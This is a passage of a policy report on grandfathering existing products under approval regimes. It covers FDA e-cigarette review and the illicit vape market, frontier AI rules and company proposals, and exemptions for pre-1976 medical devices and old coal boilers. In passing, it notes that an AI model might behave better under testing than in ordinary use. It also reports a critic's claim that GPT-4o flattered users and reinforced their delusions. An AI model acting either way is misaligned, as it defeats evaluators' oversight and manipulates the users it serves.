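Other companies changed the ingredients. Some switched to synthetic nicotine, which the law did not cover until Congress changed it in 2022. At least one manufacturer then launched e-cigarettes with a nicotine-like chemical that falls outside the legal definition. Kenkel and Phillips warn that researchers know little about how addictive or safe this chemical is. Users of these products may therefore be worse off than if the company had kept using nicotine, which scientists have studied for decades.

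The same thing happens at state level. In some states that restrict flavours, sales of e-cigarettes labelled "clear" have risen. Companies market these as unflavoured, but they probably contain synthetic cooling agents. Manufacturers also relaunch brands under another name after an FDA warning. These moves cost little, and the FDA has to start again with each new product.

### Selling without applying

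A company that never applies saves the cost of the application and can sell any flavour. It risks punishment, but the penalties have so far been small. By September 2025 the FDA had sent more than 1,500 warning letters and sought fines from 89 manufacturers, 146 shops and 46 online retailers, according to Kenkel and Phillips. The maximum fine for a single violation was $21,348. If all 281 businesses had paid that once, the total would have been about $6 million. Sales of unauthorised flavoured disposable vapes came to at least $2.4 billion in 2024, according to Reuters' *Illegal U.S. vape sales worth at least $2.4 billion in 2024* (2025).

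A seller could reasonably treat the penalties as a minor business expense, even though the FDA can seek larger fines for some intentional violations and a seized shipment costs its owner far more than a fine.

Licensed convenience stores sell most of these products openly. New York's attorney general sued a group of distributors in February 2025. According to court documents, four of them supply tens of thousands of shops and take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

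Some sellers may not know that they are breaking the law. For years the FDA published no list of pending applications, so a shopkeeper could not easily tell whether a product was tolerated or its maker had never applied. Manufacturers can less plausibly claim ignorance. The FDA has publicly named Geek Bar and Foger, another Chinese brand, as illegal to import or sell, and both were among the five leading brands in early 2026.

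Until May 2026 the FDA had not authorised any fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, so a company that made nothing else had good reason not to apply. It would have paid for an application it expected the agency to reject.

### How large is the unauthorised market?

Estimates of the share of vape sales made up of unauthorised products range from 35 to 86 percent, mostly because they count different things. The high figure comes from Truth Initiative's analysis of scanner data up to March 2024. Schoute and colleagues, who have the most recent detailed estimate, matched barcodes scanned in shops against the FDA's list of authorised products by brand, model, flavour, nicotine strength and volume. Reuters counted only flavoured disposables, using sales data that an industry source attributed to the research firm Circana, which would not confirm it. Altria told investors that illicit products made up more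 than 70 percent of the category, according to CSP Daily News, and AsiaOne's *Authorities raid factory making illegal Chinese vapes in the US* (2026) gives a similar estimate from British American Tobacco.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Unauthorised share | Who paid or supplied the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Initiative | To March 2024 | Dollar sales in shops, excluding vape shops and online | 86.3% | Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking group |
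| Ganz and colleagues | 2024 | Convenience-store sales | 86.2% | National Cancer Institute and FDA |
| Reuters | 2024 | Dollar sales in shops; flavoured disposables only | 35% | An industry source |
| Schoute and colleagues | Four weeks to 28 December 2025 | Dollar sales in shops, excluding vape shops and online | 69.4% | Bloomberg Philanthropies |
| Altria | Reported in early 2026 | The e-cigarette category | Over 70% | Altria |
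| British American Tobacco | Reported in November 2026 | All US vape sales | About 70%, worth £7 billion a year | British American Tobacco |

Every funder has an interest in the subject. Anti-smoking groups and tobacco companies both want more action against illegal products, and a high estimate helps them argue for it. Ganz and colleagues disclose that one of the five researchers behind the 2025 convenience-store study has chaired an FDA advisory board on tobacco and another has consulted for makers of drugs that help people quit smoking. Still, the main estimates rest on scanner data and a public list of authorised products, which leaves limited room for bias.

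The scanner data probably understate the problem, because they miss vape shops and online retailers, which break the rules more often. This omission matters less for teenage use, since *The Impact of US Food and Drug Administration's Advisory and Enforcement Actions* cites surveys in which fewer than a quarter of young users get their e-cigarettes from those sources.

The unauthorised share of e-cigarette sales appears to have fallen quickly, from 96.7 percent in convenience stores in 2023 to 86.2 percent in 2024, and to 69.4 percent in a wider range of shops in December 2025. Most of this fall may have come from the FDA authorising products that had been on sale for years, rather than from shops removing illegal devices. The FDA authorised the tobacco flavours of Vuse Alto, considered the best-selling e-cigarette, in 2024, and Juul in 2025. Juul alone had 19.7 percent of tracked sales, which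 is more than the drop between 2024 and 2025.

Unauthorised products include cartridges as well as Chinese disposables. In December 2025, half of cartridge sales by value were unauthorised, as were 97.6 percent of disposable sales. Disposables made up about 41 percentage points of the 69.4 percent of total sales that were unauthorised, and cartridges about 28. The unauthorised cartridges include Vuse Alto menthol, which is made by one of the companies that complain about the unauthorised market.

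### Did delay or weak enforcement create this market?

Helix and NJOY argue in their lawsuit that the FDA's delays created the illicit market. They say that while they waited for decisions, Chinese manufacturers sold huge quantities of products that nobody had submitted for review. Two Texas shops that joined the suit say they are losing customers to competitors that stock these products.

The timing is a problem for this account. Vuse, Juul and NJOY stayed on sale while the FDA reviewed their applications, and in 2022 they still had more than two-thirds of convenience-store e-cigarette sales. Smokers could therefore still buy from a company that took part in review. Disposables supplied the fruit and sweet flavours that smokers could not get in cartridges.

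In December 2025, authorised e-cigarettes had 93 percent of tobacco-flavoured sales but no sales in flavours other than tobacco and menthol, which made up 39 percent of the whole market. Faster reviews would not have changed that, because the FDA was refusing these flavours. The industry therefore has a stronger case against the FDA's standard for flavours than against its slowness. Delay did keep newer products from companies such as Altria and Juul off the market, and some of those might have won customers back from disposable e-cigarettes.

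Public health groups blame enforcement. Truth Initiative calls the FDA's review methodical but its removal of illegal products slow. Louisiana is the best test of tougher enforcement, because it charges manufacturers a fee for each listed product and fines them $1,000 a day for selling unlisted ones. By July 2024, eight months after the list came out, nicotine sales from e-cigarettes were 63 percent below the benchmark. Sales then recovered, and the gap had closed by April 2025. Laws in Alabama and Oklahoma had no detectable effect on overall sales. Oklahoma has no penalties, but Alabama has the same daily fine as Louisiana, so the fine alone cannot explain why Louisiana's results differed.

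Ali and colleagues suspect that enforcement in Louisiana weakened over time, but the state publishes little about it. Some sales may also have moved to vape shops, which the data don't cover. The episode shows that sales can fall quickly and then return, perhaps when enforcement weakens.

In early 2025, large FDA seizures and President Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods reduced the supply of disposable e-cigarettes, though imports later recovered. Monthly sales in tracked stores were about 15 percent lower in March 2026 than in December 2024. British American Tobacco and Altria have both said this year that enforcement is having an effect, and British American Tobacco credits it for its own higher sales.

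Major Chinese vape brands appear to be moving production to the United States, out of reach of border seizures. On 30 October 2026, police and federal agents raided a warehouse complex in Chino, California, and found about 850,000 vapes and components, as well as machines for branding and packaging. A person involved in the investigation told Reuters that this was the first evidence of such a move. Even if every item had been a finished vape, they would have covered less than three days of disposable vape sales in tracked stores.

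US manufacturers must register their factories and list their products, but foreign ones do not have to until the FDA issues a regulation, which it proposed in June 2026. The FDA (2026) expects the rule to help it identify illegal imports more efficiently and inspect factories abroad. This would help against obscure brands but would do less about Geek Bar, which the FDA identified long ago. A company that ignores the duty to get authorisation may well ignore the duty to register.

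Australia is a useful comparison because its illegal market did not grow out of a backlog of product applications. From 2021 Australians needed a doctor's prescription to buy nicotine e-cigarettes. Kenkel and Phillips calculate from two studies that illegal sales nonetheless made up between 76 and 97 percent of use. Enforcement was weak there too, because e-cigarettes without nicotine were legal, importers did not declare the nicotine in theirs, and officials needed a laboratory test to prove it was there. In 2024 Australia dropped the prescription requirement and restricted sales to pharmacies. Britain regulates e-cigarettes more loosely and promotes them to smokers, but Kenkel and Phillips give no figure for its illegal market.

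On this evidence, people bought illegal e-cigarettes mainly for flavours the FDA would not allow, and weak enforcement let ordinary shops sell them. Delay mattered less, though it made enforcement harder. So many products were awaiting a decision or in litigation that inspectors had to work out the status of each one before acting.

Kenkel and Phillips warn that stricter enforcement could also send people back to cigarettes, because some smokers use illegal flavoured e-cigarettes to quit. They suggest that the illegal market might be better for public health than strict enforcement of the present rules. That depends on how many smokers would go back and how many teenagers would never start, and they do not calculate the net effect.

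### What companies measured and changed because of review

Review also gave the public information it probably would not otherwise have. To win a marketing order, companies had to measure what their devices release and how people use them. When the FDA authorised the NJOY Ace, it concluded that people who used only NJOY products had lower exposure to harmful chemicals than smokers did. Juul and NJOY also studied whether more smokers switched when using menthol or tobacco flavours, a comparison they had no obvious commercial reason to make unless a regulator asked for it.

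Large companies might have done some of this research anyway, to persuade smokers or defend themselves in court. But they would have chosen the questions and could have kept unfavorable results private, whereas applicants must submit them to the FDA.

The clearest product change came from Glas, whose device unlocks only for users who have proved their age. The FDA did not order the company to build the lock, but it enabled Glas to meet a requirement that every other maker of fruit flavours had failed to meet, so competitors now have a strong reason to develop their own. An age check makes a device less convenient, and a company that can sell fruit flavours without one has little reason to add it, though Glas may have planned the lock as a selling point from the start.

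Unauthorised brands put their effort into things other than review, such as protecting themselves from counterfeiters. Boxes from the Chino raid carried codes that buyers could scan to confirm that a Geek Bar was genuine. The codes did not show whether anyone had tested the vapour.

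## What approval rules exist or are proposed for frontier AI, and how do they treat released models?

A company can release a frontier AI model in the United States without anyone's permission. Developers have voluntarily agreed to let the government test some models before release. Three bills before Congress would let officials stop a release, and one of them would also require developers of advanced models to wait for approval. Most of the laws and proposals barely address models already in use.

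### Federal policy in December 2026

The oldest arrangement is a set of testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when the office had a different name. Under these agreements, CAISI evaluates models before release, according to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law. CAISI cannot delay a release, even if it finds a problem.

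President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second channel. Section 3(a) tells officials to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, then decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but had no unusual hacking skill would fall outside this definition.

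Under section 3(b), the voluntary preview of up to 30 days comes before a developer releases a covered model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no waiting time before public release. Section 3(c), which rules out mandatory licensing, begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize", so agencies can't use the order as a basis for licensing, but Congress could still require it by law. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of the order in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

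On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company has to form a team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. A company that misses the date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The audits may find problems that a company's own staff missed, but an auditor's objection would not legally stop a release.

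### Bills in Congress

Three detailed bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a newsletter article that welcomes all three, compares their terms. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

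The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is the only one that would require pre-deployment approval of advanced models. Independent organisations, rather than government staff, would do the testing.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test a model before the company used it, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models gain new capabilities. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

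The newsletter describes MONITOR's licensing as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. That does not match the June order, which lets developers decline to take part, but it may fairly describe how officials and companies deal with each other.

The bills have changed considerably in a few months. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, dates from 23 July. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The draft Senate bill of September, which would let the federal government block unsafe models, would also have overridden state AI laws and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, as Stan reported. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles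 that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

None of these bills is close to becoming law. SAFE is the only one of the three December bills with a Republican sponsor. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised one. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

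### Should the government be able to stop a release?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed plans for a federal law, and they disagree on this question. Both sell frontier models, so each has a commercial interest in rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors.

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants testing to be mandatory and the release of any model that falls short to be "blocked or reversed".

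The legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more cautious. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would also examine the models and publish its own view.

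A government agency could then step in for any of four reasons:

1. The developer has not published a required report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or not qualified.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could fine the developer or forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem. Anthropic also lists ways to limit this power, such as requiring the agency to go to court or barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

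This plan is weaker than the tobacco law because a developer would not have to wait for approval. But as under the tobacco law, the first three grounds would let the agency act on a gap in the evidence, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The size thresholds partly answer the first charge because they exempt small companies, but a company that grew past them would face costs that Anthropic already bears. Anthropic has also changed its position. In 2025 it asked Congress only for transparency about safety practices because, Amodei explains, the risks were then too unclear for stricter rules to target well.

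OpenAI proposes requiring the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and skills for it. CAISI could recommend changes, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

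In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's plan, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) objects that an evaluator that can't withhold permission has little control over releases, since it can't prevent one by publishing a warning and a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late. She is most critical of the deadline, because the rule would restrict releases least when CAISI was busiest. The agency would need enough staff to keep pace with every frontier release, and she puts the funding implied by an earlier House draft at roughly $100 million a year. A missed deadline could instead trigger a limited extension.

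The FDA's record of missed deadlines supports her. If Congress had written OpenAI's default into the tobacco law, many companies could have started selling before the agency finished reviewing their products. But the record also shows why a developer would want such a default, since applicants for new tobacco products had no remedy but a lawsuit when the FDA was late.

OpenAI has an interest in a rule that cannot delay a launch. It also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, whereas Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants CAISI, a civilian office, to lead the evaluations. The June order relies on the NSA instead.

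### Does AI meet the conditions for approval?

All these plans assume that testing a model can show how dangerous it is. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask what else must be true for approval to work. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of drug regulation at the FDA. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, supported the work.

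Approval regulation can be defined as requiring a company to test its product and then using the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Many rules have only one of these two elements, such as a duty to report test results to the government. The elements strengthen each other, because a company that needs the regulator's consent tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods more closely. A drug company also earns most from its newest products and always has more on the way, so it has good reason to keep the agency's trust. Cigarette makers had less reason to keep their regulator's trust, because they could go on earning money from exempt brands without any approval.

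According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval works for drugs because certain conditions hold. The regulator can identify the product, usually a molecule, and the company responsible for it. Doctors have known about most of the possible harms, such as liver damage, for decades, and trials with many patients show how often they occur. The FDA can tell whether a company has run a trial because companies register the drugs they are studying, and outside hospitals and statisticians take part. Selling an unapproved drug in secret is difficult, partly because insurers pay only for recognised treatments. There are also few enough companies for the agency to monitor.

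Frontier AI meets this last condition for now, since Khan counts roughly five leading developers. It fits the others less well.

An AI model is hard to define as a product because a developer or customer can change what it does by training it further or by building it into software that lets it use other tools. Each version may carry different risks. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who take the same drug, but regulators may learn little about one version of a model from an incident with another. Customers who adapt a model may also lack the expertise to test it or access to confidential information about how it works. Even an unreleased model can be dangerous, because someone could steal it and use it, whereas a failed drug in a laboratory is unlikely to hurt anyone. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a company should need approval before it trains a large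 model, or even before it runs a large data centre.

Deep uncertainty is a bigger problem. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is, and with AI nobody can be sure that the list is complete. Testers look for harms they have thought of, as banks and their supervisors did before 2008, when their stress tests left out a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that a regulator should not choose the strictest possible rule just because it can imagine the end of the world.

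An unsafe drug mostly hurts the people who take it, but a dangerous AI model could hurt people in countries where nobody had approved or used it. A company could also avoid strict rules by moving to a country with weaker ones. International agreement on minimum rules would therefore matter much more for AI than it has for medicines.

Enforcement is difficult even in established fields. Five years after the FDA approved a set of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 31 percent of their commitments to do follow-up studies. Government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI. However, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice it, which gives regulators one advantage.

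Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval, but suggest that governments start with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and learn from them. American drug regulation developed this way. From 1906 the government could inspect medicines and remove them only after they were on sale. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof that they worked from 1962. The FDA also learned to accept early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients lived longer. An AI regulator would need similar early signs of catastrophic risk, and Carpenter and Ezell see the lack of them as perhaps the most important obstacle.

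This plan's acknowledged weakness is its slow pace. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and some AI harms could be so severe that there would be little chance to learn from them.

Part of their objection has weakened since 2024. A finding about hacking is fairly easy to check, because a reported software flaw is either real or not. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities this year. Turning such findings into an agreed threshold is harder, and Khan points out that even hacking lacks a standard test. Loss of control has no accepted measure of any kind.

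### The case for and against approval

The main argument for approval is that some harms cannot be reversed. Liability works well when a court can compensate the victims and the company can afford to pay, but both conditions may fail after an engineered epidemic. Approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the model best and profits from its release.

Opponents reply that regulators rarely know enough to make such decisions well. The June order opens with a promise not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Libertarian writers whom Carpenter and Ezell cite would rely on self-regulation, a duty of care and lawsuits. Amodei, who supports blocking powers, accepts that regulators often lack information and that people usually cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is hard to control. He also complains that new drugs typically spend seven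 to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and expects AI to overload that system with new candidates. A slow AI regulator would similarly keep useful models from the public.

Some of these objections apply only if approval replaces all other safeguards. Drugs are subject to both approval and lawsuits, and AI could be as well. The risk of political abuse is harder to dismiss. An official who can block a model can also favour one company over another, which is why Anthropic proposes letting developers challenge the agency in court.

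Present evidence supports a power to stop dangerous releases more strongly than it supports requiring approval of every frontier model. Officials could block a release when tests clearly show a danger, without having to certify that a model is safe in ways nobody can yet measure. But testing would have to be mandatory and finished before release. Otherwise officials could learn of the danger too late, as they can under the voluntary system.

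### What the texts say about models already released

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rules on older models. Under Article 111(3), developers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so older models get a transition period but no permanent exemption. The duties include technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk evaluations and incident reports. Developers do not need approval to release a model, but Article 93 lets the European Commission have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled afterwards.

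Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act treats high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, more like cigarettes already on the market in 2007. As adopted in 2024, it exempts systems in use before 2 August 2026 until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both the high-risk rules and the 2026 cutoff.

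California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but neither law lets the state block a release, and neither exempts older models. California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. An older model that stays the same needs no report, but the developer must still report serious safety incidents involving it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

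The June order does not address released models. Section 3(b) lets developers ask about models "under development", and the order does not require anyone to retest or withdraw a model.

Anthropic proposes no cutoff date either, but its plan would apply to older models. Developers would have to publish a risk report every six months covering all the models they offer to outside users, and "in extreme cases" the agency could make them restrict access to a model already in use. OpenAI's plan would require an evaluation only before public release and does not mention models released before the rule began. It would still affect some of them, because federal agencies could not use a frontier system that had never gone through a recognised safety evaluation.

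No cutoff date appears in published accounts of the three December bills. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Developers could release several generations of models in that time.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic has already withdrawn models from all its users to avoid the risk of non-compliance, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. But some developers publish models as files that anyone can download, and they can't take back the copies or see how people use them. A power to recall would therefore achieve much less for these models.

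| Rule or proposal | What triggers the main duty | Cutoff date | Duty on older models | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | The developer volunteers | None | None | No |
| California, SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | None | Incident reports | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | None | Similar to California | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | 2 August 2025 | Full compliance by 2 August 2027 | Restriction or withdrawal after release |
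| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (2024 text) | Placing a system on the EU market or putting it into service | 2 August 2026 | None until a significant design change; by 2 August 2030 for public authorities | Withdrawal by national authorities |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release of an advanced model | None reported | None reported | Yes, approval required first |
| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Internal or external deployment | None reported | None reported | Yes |
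| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Development of advanced models | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| Anthropic's proposal | Developer passes the size thresholds | None | Risk reports; limits on use in extreme cases | Yes, on listed grounds |
| OpenAI's proposal | Public release of the most capable models | None | Incident reports; evaluation before federal use | No |

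## Should AI systems released before the rules start be exempt?

People rely on AI models that have already been released, and the regulator may not have the staff to review them all at once. These are good reasons not to pull the models from the market on the day an approval law begins, but they mostly justify a delay of months. Two older US exemptions, for medical devices and coal-fired power plants, lasted for decades.

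### What users and developers would lose

On 12 June 2026 the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released less than a week earlier. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, so the company switched both models off for everyone. In a statement, Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*). The shutdown frustrated customers across the security and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Fable returned worldwide after the government relaxed its controls at the end of the month (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government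 standoff*).

Some users also grow attached to a particular model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back because some paying customers preferred it and wanted more time to switch. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

In tobacco, reliance was a strong argument for leaving existing products on sale, because removing them could have sent former smokers back to cigarettes. Losing an AI model is usually less serious, because customers can switch to another after testing it and adjusting their software. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available models. These periods are a reasonable guide to how long customers need, and both are far shorter than a permanent exemption.

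People may also cling to a product because of the feature a reviewer would object to, as with nicotine in cigarettes. One critic argued in VentureBeat that GPT-4o tended to flatter its users and reinforce their delusions, and that the campaign to save it showed how well this worked, though that is one person's opinion.

Developers can argue that they trained their models under the old rules and should not lose their investment because Congress changed those rules. In *Still your grandfather's boiler*, a draft study of power plants, Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022) accept that exempting existing plants makes investment less risky and is sometimes fair. Tobacco companies had the best claim to fairness in 2011, because the FDA's guidance came so late. Companies with years of warning have a weaker claim, and AI developers have had some warning. Carpenter and Ezell recall that Gary Marcus,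 an emeritus professor, urged Congress in 2023 to set up an FDA-like regime for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have since proposed mandatory testing.

### Would an exemption save the regulator's time?

In early December 2026 Anthropic listed 16 active models and two more that it planned to retire. If each of the five or so leading developers had as many, a new regulator would start with about 90 models, though many would not be at the frontier. If it could review ten at a time and each review took six months, it would need four and a half years to review them all, and by then the developers would probably have retired nearly all of them.

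The FDA saved a lot of work in 2018 by dropping low-risk provisional products from its queue, but the 2007 exemption didn't reduce the large number of later applications for newer products. An AI regulator would have far fewer products to review, but each review would need scarce experts.

Distraction could also be more harmful. Under the federal law OpenAI proposes, a developer could release a new model if the testing agency missed its deadline, so every week the agency's experts spent on an old model would make it more likely that a new one was released untested. That is a good reason to review old models later, or to review only the most dangerous ones, but a permanent exemption goes further than necessary.

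### How much does real use prove?

A model that millions of people have used for a year has a record that a new model lacks. Customers have complained about its faults, and researchers and criminals have tried to get around its safeguards. Supporters of exemption can reasonably argue that this record is better evidence than a laboratory test.

In 2009, Congress had decades of evidence from use that cigarettes were harmful, and exempted them anyway. Such evidence protects people only if someone has a duty to collect it and someone has the power to act on it.

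Ordinary use is also a poor test for rare disasters. Millions of people could use a model for a year without any of them trying to make a biological weapon, so an uneventful year would be little evidence about whether the model could help someone who did try.

### Who gains, and do companies rush to beat the date?

The owner of an exempt product can keep selling it while competitors wait for approval. Cigarette makers could also use their exempt brands as predicates for new ones. AI developers would probably gain less in the long run. If they earn most from their newest products, as drug companies do, an exempt model will lose much of its value when better ones arrive. In the first few months after the law takes effect, though, the exempt models would be the newest on sale, and no rival could release anything comparable without waiting for approval.

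The tobacco record contains little proof that companies rush products out before a deadline, because the counts of reports and applications show when companies filed them, not when they launched their products.

Power companies, by contrast, adapted when they saw regulation coming. For *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994*, Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021) collected data on nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the United States. In 1963 Congress gave the federal government its first power to control air pollution. Officials barely used it, but utilities took it as a sign of stricter rules to come. They built taller chimneys, installed equipment to capture pollution and tended to avoid counties with pollution monitors. Among coal plants in polluted counties, only those dating from before 1963 became less productive when the stricter rules arrived in the 1970s.

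So companies may prepare for rules instead of rushing to act before they start. But the local pollution limits in that study applied to old plants as well as new ones, so a utility could not escape them by building early. It also had to commit to each plant for decades. An AI developer can much more easily release a system a few weeks early, and a permanent exemption would reward it for doing so. Lawmakers can remove that reward by choosing a cutoff date that has already passed, as Congress did for cigarettes.

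### Medical devices sold before 1976

When Congress introduced classes of medical device in 1976, it let devices that were on sale before 28 May of that year stay on the market. The highest-risk class includes pacemakers and replacement heart valves. New devices in this class normally need full approval, which requires the maker to provide evidence that they are safe and effective. But if a high-risk type was on sale before the cutoff, a company could bring out a new device of that type by showing that it was substantially equivalent to an existing one. It could do so until the FDA either required full approval for the type or moved it to a lower class.

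Congress expected every high-risk device to go through full approval eventually, and in 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) found that the agency was still using the shorter route for some high-risk devices years later. In fiscal years 2003 to 2007, it cleared 228 of 342 submissions for high-risk devices through that route. These submissions were more likely than those for lower-risk devices to be for implants or for devices that keep a patient alive. In October 2008, 20 types of high-risk device could still use the shorter route, and officials gave no date for ending this. The FDA began working through the remaining types in 2009 and missed its own target of 2015. According to GAO, it finished in December 2019, 43 years after the cutoff.

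This exemption was supposed to be temporary. It lasted because each device type stayed exempt until the FDA acted, and for most of that time the FDA had to write a regulation for each type.

The exemption also spread to newer products through comparison with older ones. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the family tree of 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Surgeons implant these meshes to support weak tissue. The trees contained 400 older devices, and 97 percent of these descended from six meshes that were on sale before 1976. The makers of those six had not needed to prove that they were safe and effective. The link was easy to miss because the maker of a new mesh typically cited a predicate less than five years old, and the chain behind it ran back about seven generations.

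Zargar and Carr also found that 12 of the 74 new meshes with a known ancestry, or 16 percent, descended from meshes that companies had recalled for serious flaws in design or material. Descent does not prove that a new mesh has the same flaw, but *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices with a seriously recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall themselves as matched devices without such a predicate.

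However, using predicates with known faults as the standard for new devices was more dangerous than using old predicates. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study by Alexander Everhart and colleagues of more than 35,000 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. Recalls were about 81 percent more common among devices with three or more predicates under recall than among those with none. Devices with newer predicates were also more likely to be recalled, possibly because there has been more time for an old predicate's faults to appear. That explanation would support the argument from real use.

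### Coal plants under the Clean Air Act

The device studies did not measure whether exemption kept devices in use longer. Economists have measured this for coal-fired boilers, which make the steam in a power plant.

In 1977 Congress required new large boilers to remove most of the sulfur dioxide, which damages the lungs and causes acid rain, from their smoke. In practice this meant installing a scrubber, which cost between $25 million and $150 million for a 100-megawatt boiler. Owners of new boilers also needed a permit, which took an average of 496 days for coal boilers from 2002 to 2014. Owners of existing boilers were exempt from these federal requirements unless they made substantial modifications.

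Lawmakers expected the old boilers to close after about 30 years. At a hearing, Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then more than 20 years old would be gone within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to Bialek and colleagues.

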